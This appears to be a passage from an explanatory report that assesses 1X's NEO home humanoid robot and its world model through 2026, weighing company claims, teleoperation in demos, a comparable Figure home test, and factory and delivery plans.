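Nine days after the launch, Jang described the update as part of "a realistic path towards the product working" and wrote that the company was still early in its mission. 1X was more confident on 4 June 2026, when it announced its World Model Lab and wrote that "the recipe for fully autonomous humanoids clicked" when NEO was able to carry out completely unseen tasks.

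The laboratory's founding thesis was that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem", but the January model was largely a product of fine-tuning, since 1X had adapted an existing video generator to NEO. NVIDIA titled its article on this type of robot policy *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*. 1X now wanted to include human, robot and simulated data from the start of training.

Fine-tuning greatly reduced the errors in distance that 1X blamed on the generator's single-camera footage, but did not remove them. A model that learns from robot data throughout its training might represent distances better, but 1X published no comparison of the two approaches. 1X also had a commercial reason to train its own models, since it described the right mixture of data as the only lasting advantage a company in this field can have.

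1X's June plan gave people a larger role than its January press release had suggested. In January, the company contrasted NEO with robots that depend on data from human operators, but the new plan included data from remotely operated robots in training. Reinforcement learning and data collection by deployed robots came later in the plan, after a wide range of other data, so most of NEO's self-improvement was still to come.

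### NEO's record up to December 2026

In July 2026, 1X presented new hands for NEO. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that each hand has 25 degrees of freedom, counting three in the wrist, and sensors that detect pressure and slipping. In the demonstration, NEO screwed in a light bulb and picked grapes. But 钟 also relayed a report from WIRED that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. The demonstration is therefore evidence of what the hands can do, but little evidence of what the world model can do. The sensors could measure how firmly NEO is gripping, which video cannot show, but the January system had no input for touch. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, also wrote that the impressive hardware still needed reliable autonomy before NEO could handle everyday chores.

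No independent test of the January model appears to have been published. Merritt's article, with its headline that NEO "still needs help", is dated 26 February 2026 in Fortune, but it comes from the October 2025 launch and does not describe the new system.

Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, published a more demanding test in September 2026. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), Figure tried its robot in 30 homes that were new to it, used one checkpoint per task across all the homes, and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Pretraining on human video raised the success rate from 9% to 56%, with the task data, network design and test conditions unchanged. This supports 1X's view that human video is valuable, and the 30 homes make it better evidence about household use than 1X's own trials. But Figure, like 1X, tested its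 own product, and its result can't show how NEO would do in the same homes.

Token Runner also quotes a reply that Børnich posted in October 2025, after a reviewer discussed how much of NEO's work was teleoperated. Børnich hoped the robots 1X shipped in 2026 would be mostly autonomous, but wrote that the company had decided to promise only what already worked. The January press release departed from that policy. Token Runner's article, dated 28 October 2026, quotes 1X's page as offering a human expert for any chore NEO does not know. Owners would not need the expert if NEO could complete any request by itself.

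1X had meanwhile started making NEO in Hayward, California. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that the first robots were going to internal testing, including 1X's home-testing programme, before any went to customers. The company planned to make its first deliveries to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

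On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming". Some 1X employees were using NEO heads at home without the bodies. In a video from the company's chief designer, one of these heads, a factory reject, found and played a film on Apple TV when asked. This is useful for a home assistant, but it does not require the robot to predict how an object will move.

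1X also does not appear to have published evidence that NEO had improved through practice. In August, the January post was still at the top of its research list. To show self-improvement, the company could measure NEO's success at a task such as pulling a tissue from a box, train the model on NEO's own attempts, and repeat the test with the box in new places. Customer deliveries had apparently not begun by early November, so any such practice would have had to come from the robots 1X kept for its own testing.
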